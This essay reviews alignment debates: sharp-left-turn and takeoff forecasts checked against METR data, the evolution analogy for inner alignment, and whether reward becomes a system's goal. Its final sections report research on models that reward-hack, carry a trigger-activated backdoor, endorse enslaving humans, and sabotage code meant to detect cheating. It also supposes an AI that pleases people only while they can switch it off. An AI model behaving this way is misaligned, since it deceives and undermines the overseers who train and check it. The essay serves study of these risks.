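In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes the human leap in ability to a bottleneck that AI training does not have. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden burst of AI ability that outruns the methods for keeping AI aligned. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most species, nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies, and only selection on genes carries information to the next generation.

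Human culture preserves some of what people learn in their lifetimes. Even if only one ten-thousandth is preserved, each generation passes on the equivalent of about 120,000 adjustments in the time selection takes a single step. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The two kinds of step are not the same size, but the gap is large enough that the argument would hold even if the estimate were considerably wrong. On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the sudden change came when people could build on what earlier generations had learned.

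AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. They often train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses much more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, reusing all the computing power used to train its predecessors would add only about 11 per cent to its own.

Pope's argument explains why human progress was so fast after culture took off better than it explains why only humans got that far. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, so the bottleneck was never complete. Something still had to make human learning accurate enough for knowledge to accumulate, and Yudkowsky could say that this was the small change with enormous effects.

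AI may also have a bottleneck. An agent can spend hours learning about a problem and then lose most of what it learned when the task ends, unless developers save the work or train on it. An efficient way to pool this learning across millions of copies might speed up progress considerably. But it would probably make less unused learning available than the change in Pope's account did, since developers already train models on much of what people and earlier models have written.

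Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. He expects AI systems that help with AI research, or that gather their own training data, to speed up progress. But he thinks these effects will be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and that evidence about current AI is a better guide to them than human evolution is.

### What each side expected to see

The 2021 exchange gives some idea of what Christiano and Yudkowsky expected before AI became far more capable than people.

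| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Useful abilities | Poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with slow progress through the human range on many tasks | Occasional jumps, and early systems that may have little effect on the economy |
| AI research | AI doubles the speed of the whole field well before the most extreme changes | AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it |
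| World economy | A doubling in four years before the first doubling in one | Growth of about 5 per cent a year until a sudden end |

Yudkowsky said his more confident predictions were about a later stage, when AI is already well beyond human level. Smooth progress before then is therefore only weak evidence against him.

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling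 about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

METR had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about seven hours over the same 20 months. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, the trend up to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, starting from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The actual figure was higher, but models passed through many intermediate levels. This looks more like Christiano's picture than like a leap from chimpanzee to human, although the growth rate has not stayed constant.

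The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their lengths. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

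### A change in what training rewards

Progress sped up around the time developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 196.5 days for the whole record. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers also began letting models compute more before answering, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much reinforcement learning contributed.

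The pattern of gains is more informative. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* described striking improvements on tasks where answers are easy to verify. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the best score rose from about 10 to 25 per cent in less than a year. These gains came largely without bigger training runs. But Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index based on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such settings.

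This changed what the training signal selects for, from predicting text to getting the answer right. All major developers adopted the new method within a short time, so Christiano was too confident that such a shift would not happen across the whole field. His account of chimpanzees fits the result well, because the newly rewarded abilities improved fastest.

However, the intended objective did not change. Developers adopted reinforcement learning because they wanted more useful models, and earlier models could already write code and solve some mathematical problems. That may be why the change produced a steeper curve instead of a sudden leap. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power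 and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's latest doubling time does not show a slowdown yet.

Ngo's concern about easily measured tasks also looks justified. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are behind on tasks that are hard to score, but Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on them.

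METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are much shorter and grow more slowly on messy work inside companies.

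OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports Naam on the length. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on this work was about three hours, compared with 27 hours in METR's results. The evidence on growth is less clear. Agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, more than the 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks they had completed in March, so the length of task they could do 23 per cent of the time had more than doubled in seven months. But Naam's claim about slow growth concerns tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, and reliability may well improve more slowly.

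### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is a better test of smoothness in one respect, because its training signal has hardly changed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models' loss when predicting the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

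Progress during the slow period was uneven. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate. The loss then barely changed until GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz notes that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

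The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks public information explains most of the change. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It solved the problem around March 2026 and applied the accumulated improvements together, with more computing power. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. If gw is right, a gap between what researchers knew and what they could use produced a burst of progress, even though OpenAI had been pursuing a lower loss all along. Ngo's argument allows for this, but Christiano's holds only if such gaps are small or rare.

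Some abilities changed more suddenly than the loss did. For example, OpenAI's run of results on open mathematical problems began after a single upgrade. Pachocki and Yudkowsky have both pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and this supports Yudkowsky's view that steady technical progress can have abrupt results. But scores on FrontierMath had already been rising for some time. Most of a proof doesn't solve an open problem, so steady improvement in mathematical skill can look like a jump when we count only solved problems.

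### AI that speeds up AI research

A feedback loop in AI research, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors, would come closer to Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement) summarises METR's 11-week examination of internal data at Anthropic. METR's best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

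Outsiders cannot fully check that share. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers only one company and abilities that are relatively easy to measure.

Including internal models also changes the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. With unreleased models included, the curve shows a continuing acceleration. What looks like a jump to the public may therefore partly reflect when a company releases its models.

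In 2021 Christiano described AI that doubles the speed of AI research as the stage to look for. He said the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit within a year of the first. Progress could therefore be smooth in his sense and still become extremely fast. METR's finding resembles the beginning of this process, but Christiano meant that the entire field would move twice as fast, even with its practical delays, and one company's results cannot establish that.

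The economic predictions remain untested. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19 per cent a year needed to double it in four years. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth at this stage, and Christiano's forecast would fail only if output doubled in a single year without a four-year doubling first.

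## Does the objective decide what the trained system will want?

Natural selection favoured human ancestors whose genes spread, but hardly anyone makes decisions in order to spread their genes. People want food, status and love, and many use contraception to have sex without having children. Alignment researchers often cite this as evidence that an AI system need not want what its training signal measures. If they are right, we could know whether a signal is broad or narrow without knowing what the system's goals will be.

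### The argument from contraception

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its standard form. The paper distinguishes the purpose a system gets from the process that made it from any goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer shaped it to, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. Most image classifiers are like the cap, but a mesa-optimiser searches for good plans and has a goal of its own.

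Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy in which evolution is an optimiser that produced human brains, and brains are mesa-optimisers with goals of their own. People care little about how common their gene variants become, so they can act in ways that lower their fitness, such as deciding not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist.

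Their example from AI is an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a later maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first goes to the door and the second to the chair. The reward correctly measured what the developers wanted. Even if one training maze in 100 had a blue door, the agent that seeks red would succeed in the other 99.

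Developers can therefore go wrong in two ways. The training signal may differ from what they intend, as when raters reward flattery. Hubinger and colleagues call this the outer alignment problem. The system's own goal may also differ from the signal, which they call the inner alignment problem. Varied training helps with the inner problem, but only for differences between the goal and the signal that show up in the training data.

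Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion. In 2022 Soares pointed out that apes could not reason about genetic fitness, so hunger and sexual desire had to drive them to survive and reproduce. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Yudkowsky added, in the list of arguments that MIRI published, that human behaviour separated from genetic fitness late. Farming did not cause the separation, but contraception arrived with many other technologies, too quickly for selection to respond. An AI system might likewise behave as intended for most of its development and stop doing so when its abilities grew quickly.

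Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument for general readers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* presents the argument under the heading "You Don't Get What You Train For". Transformer's *Book Review* picks out one of the book's examples, the invention of calorie-free sweeteners. Sweetness used to indicate energy, so selection favoured a liking for it, but chemists can now supply sweetness without the energy. The book also imagines aliens who know that selection trained human taste buds to seek energy-rich food. They might predict that people would crave bear fat with honey and salt, but people buy ice cream.

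Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the preferences of an advanced AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. *Review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* objects that such a central claim needs much more support, for instance from cases where this kind of misalignment has already happened. This is a fair criticism of the argument from evolution. Sweeteners show that a desire can be satisfied without providing what made it useful, but we can't infer from one species how often this happens or how far it goes.

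*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals for humans to miss, but it also restates the argument without attributing goals to evolution: fitness corresponds to a loss, humans do not want to minimise that loss, and therefore AI systems will not want to minimise theirs. This conclusion is too strong. Humans show that selecting for something does not always produce a desire for it, but one counterexample is not enough to predict what AI systems will want.

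### Did humans miss the target?

The argument also treats fitness as one constant target. If selection instead targets particular traits, humans still have most of the goals it gave them.

Selection favoured ancestors who enjoyed sex, wanted children, looked after them and also cared about other things, such as their standing in the group. Most people still have these desires. The desire for sex was never enough by itself, because a human baby dies unless someone cares for it for years. Limiting the size of a family isn't new either. *The Anthropology of Childhood* reports that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 recorded births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and get little work out of them, so they tend to want fewer children than farmers, whose children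 help on the farm.

On this view, people have always weighed having children against other things, and those who now have few children are doing the same in new conditions. In a 2022 survey, 78 per cent of people had children or wanted them. An AI system trained to care only about human well-being might keep its goal more reliably than people keep their desire for children, because its training would not have given it competing desires.

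Critics reply that the argument is about old desires having different results now, and that it never required humans to have acquired new ones. The same wish for sex, children and a comfortable life may lead to six children in one century and one in the next. Similarly, an AI system that cares only about staying switched on has a reason to please people while they can switch it off. Once they can't, it loses that reason, although its goal hasn't changed.

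Some desires also leave behaviour much more open than others. Blinking is close to a fixed response, but curiosity, altruism and fear of death do not specify any action, so people have to work out what to do about them. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Once science made it possible, the same altruism and fear of death led people to mass-produce vaccines and set up international organisations, and smallpox was eradicated. Someone who watched only their behaviour might have thought humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

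Those who think humans have kept their goals answer that an ancient Greek could have understood why people wanted to end smallpox, just as modern readers understand Homer's characters. This is a good reason to doubt that human values have changed beyond recognition. It offers less reassurance about AI, because a system can do great harm with a motive everyone understands.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by training for particular traits instead of one abstract target. Selecting for reaching doors also selected for reaching red things, and selecting for fitness also selected for whatever went with fitness in the ancestral environment. The process favours anything that leads to the same behaviour in training, and the result depends partly on which of these things is easiest to build. An explicit desire for fitness was probably hard to build. A dragonfly's brain is too small to contain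 the idea, and an early human who tried to calculate which meal would lead to the most descendants would often have got it wrong.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested a version of this idea by searching for the best reward to build into a simple learning agent. The agent spends its life learning to earn more of its inner reward, but the researchers judge it by a separate measure of fitness. The best reward is

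r* = arg max_r E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a life in which the agent learns from reward r, and F is the fitness of that history. The average, E, runs over all the environments into which the agent might be born. Fitness can itself serve as the reward, so the best reward does at least as well as fitness does, and it may do better.

In the first experiment, the agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and at least 0.5 when it was not hungry. It therefore penalised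 thirst directly, although thirst did not count towards fitness.

Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between a hungry agent's reward when it was thirsty and when it wasn't. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank plenty of water but ate too seldom.

The second experiment put the food in two boxes. A closed box normally contained food, but the agent had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, however, each life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best of 54,000 rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes worthwhile in itself. The agent therefore practised on empty boxes and could exploit them as soon as food arrived. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn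 at that point that boxes led to food. If an animal practised on empty boxes, psychologists would probably call it play.

A later experiment produced a much larger difference. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, hid a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could not see a worm until it reached it, and it planned its moves as if worms would appear where it had found them before. Its reward was

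r = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second term is a reward for novelty. It is 0 for an action the agent took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago.

| Inner reward | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on novelty (β₂) | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
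| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With fitness as its reward, the agent usually got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than it would have eaten by wandering. The best reward gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating. This reward kept the agent exploring, which made up for the agent's poor understanding of where worms appear.

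These worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose what a reward could depend on. But the explanation applies more widely, because any learner with a short life or a poor model of the world can benefit from rewards for useful intermediate steps. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by simply maximising its number of descendants. Selection may have given people desires for food and sex because their ancestors lacked that understanding.

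An AI model that knows a lot about the world needs such intermediate rewards less, so it might do well with the intended goal itself. But developers often reward the intermediate steps anyway. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. An agent can then keep pursuing the means after they stop being useful. In the first experiment, for example, the agent would still fetch water to avoid the thirst penalty even if thirst no longer prevented it from eating.

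### What in AI corresponds to evolution?

In these experiments, the search for a reward corresponds to evolution, and the agent then learns for itself. Many versions of the contraction argument compare evolution directly with gradient descent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects that comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* and instead compares evolution with the engineers who write the training code.

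| In humans | If gradient descent corresponds to evolution | If engineers correspond to evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers designing and testing code |
| Genome | The model's parameters | The code for the model and its training |
| Learning within a lifetime | Whatever the model learns while in use | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the model behaves in use | How the trained model behaves |

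Byrnes argues that engineers rarely imitate evolution. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed aircraft. People also wrote all the well-known learning algorithms and left only some adjustable settings to automatic search. He thinks this division makes sense because automatic search is good for finding things that are extremely complicated but take little computation to run, such as an image classifier that has to recognise trucks of every shape and colour. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles, and one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing millions of them would take an enormous amount of computation.

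People still write the learning algorithms for language models, as Byrnes expected. But he also thought human-level AI would probably have to keep changing its parameters as it worked, whereas language models usually answer with their parameters fixed. These models can also learn a new task within a conversation, using methods that gradient descent produced and nobody wrote. So gradient descent has done some of the design work that evolution did for the brain, and neither comparison fits completely.

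If training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, the relevant human evidence is how people's values develop from the rewards in their brains. People commonly come to value food, friends and their own children, though they do not simply maximise reward, since many refuse addictive drugs. Developers also have more control than evolution had, because they can choose the training data and intervene when they notice a system learning the wrong thing. Evolution could adjust innate rewards only from one generation to the next and could not correct what an individual learned from them.

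Byrnes still expects very difficult inner alignment problems in both cases, and does not know which would be safer. Curiosity that evolved for exploring the surrounding country can keep someone indoors playing a video game, and engineers could be just as surprised by the effects of a reward they design.

Evolution might also correspond to whatever sets a network's starting parameters. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) briefly trained each network in a population by gradient descent, then scored it. The best networks had offspring, which inherited their parents' parameters from before the training, with small random changes. As in animals, the offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned. The procedure favours networks that learn well, even if they can do nothing useful before training.

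One task was to match items with their attributes, such as learning that a canary can fly. A network with ordinary random parameters needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy. After 4,000 generations of selection, a network needed only 148, although selection had not improved performance before this training. In another task, the evolved network could balance a pole for only about 5 steps out of 1,000, no better than an untrained one, but it pushed in the same direction as successful networks more often than chance.

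The journal eLife, which published the paper with its reviews, called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that repeatedly train a little and change at random, because these might learn just as quickly without selection. The same reviewer doubted that evolution could pass on a whole set of network parameters. The other reviewer thought earlier researchers had discovered the method.

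The experiment tests the speed of learning, not goals. But if evolution sets the starting point for learning, its nearest counterpart in a chat model is pretraining, and the later training with rewards is more like a lifetime. The rewards would then act on dispositions the model had already learned from text.

### Does a system learn to want reward?

It may seem obvious that a system that learns from rewards will come to want reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He has in mind a common family of methods called policy gradients. In the simplest, each step changes the parameters θ as follows:

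θ → θ + ηR∇ln π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the system takes action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and η is the step size. The reward determines how strongly the update makes the action more or less likely. Nothing in the formula requires the system to know that rewards exist.

Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, it could press the button itself, but that would not put any rubbish in the bin. It might also change the robot so that it no longer tidied up, so a robot that cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone.

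Training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this is not enough to produce systems that pursue reward. Evolution selected humans for fitness, yet humans do not pursue fitness. Also, if reward always coincides with rubbish going into the bin, training selects for putting rubbish in the bin just as strongly as it selects for earning reward.

Turner acknowledges that the argument depends on the learning method. Some algorithms explicitly search for the action with the highest predicted reward. The agent that hunted for worms used one of these, so reward was its target by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern raised this objection about a broad range of algorithms.

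Another difficulty is that language models are trained on text about rewards before any training with rewards begins, so they may already have learned ideas about getting reward that the later training can strengthen. Turner has since said that he finds reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason. He still expects that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to completing its task.

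Cheating on coding tests does not show whether the training objective decides a model's goals. A model that writes code to fool a test may be aiming for a high score, or it may have learned a trick that worked before. The two could produce the same code in training and different behaviour elsewhere. To predict a system's goals, developers would need to know which tendencies a reward strengthened, and these can be much broader than the task.

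### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

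Control experiments helped to identify the cause. A copy of the model trained on secure code stayed normal. So did a copy trained on the same insecure code with only the users' requests changed, so that they asked for insecure code, for instance for a class on computer security. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. It then gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the marker was present, so someone who tested it without the marker would probably not have noticed the misalignment.

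A possible explanation is that models learn from pretraining text what kind of writer produces what kind of code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that the assistant is honest, and that a malicious assistant is 100 times as likely as an honest one to hide a flaw in its code. After three examples of hidden flaws, the odds are 100 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. If the user asked for the flaw, an honest assistant would supply it too, so the odds would not change. Gradient descent does not calculate odds in this way, but the reasoning fits the controls.

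Cheating can have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents about ways to exploit coding tests, then trained it with rewards on real coding tasks where such exploits worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

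In the most informative control, the researchers again changed the meaning of the behaviour, by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. So most of the wider change depended on whether cheating was something a well-behaved assistant might do in the circumstances, and not on learning to cheat alone.

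The size of the effect depends on the model. In *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in as many as 50 per cent of cases. An open-weight Qwen model had given such answers much less often than GPT-4o.

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that a model can learn to give bad advice in one field, such as medicine, and remain normal elsewhere, but only when they added a penalty for changing its behaviour in other fields. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which gave a lower loss and was less sensitive to small changes in the parameters. It seems to be easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad in one field and good in the rest. Experts surveyed earlier had not predicted that narrow training would have such broad effects.

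In these experiments, the last stage of training changed the model's character broadly, even though it covered a narrow range of tasks, because pretraining had already given the model general traits that the examples could strengthen. An image classifier that learned to mislabel cats would have no comparable traits. The breadth of a system's goals may therefore depend as much on what it has already learned as on the latest training signal.

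It is less clear that the models acquired goals at all. A model that recommends enslaving humans in one answer out of five, and otherwise answers normally, may be imitating a villain without pursuing anything. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment looks more like pursuing a goal, but it happened in about one run in eight and on a task closely related to cheating. To find out whether such a model has a stable goal, researchers would have to give it many ways to pursue the same end and check whether it keeps choosing them when they conflict with what its training rewarded.
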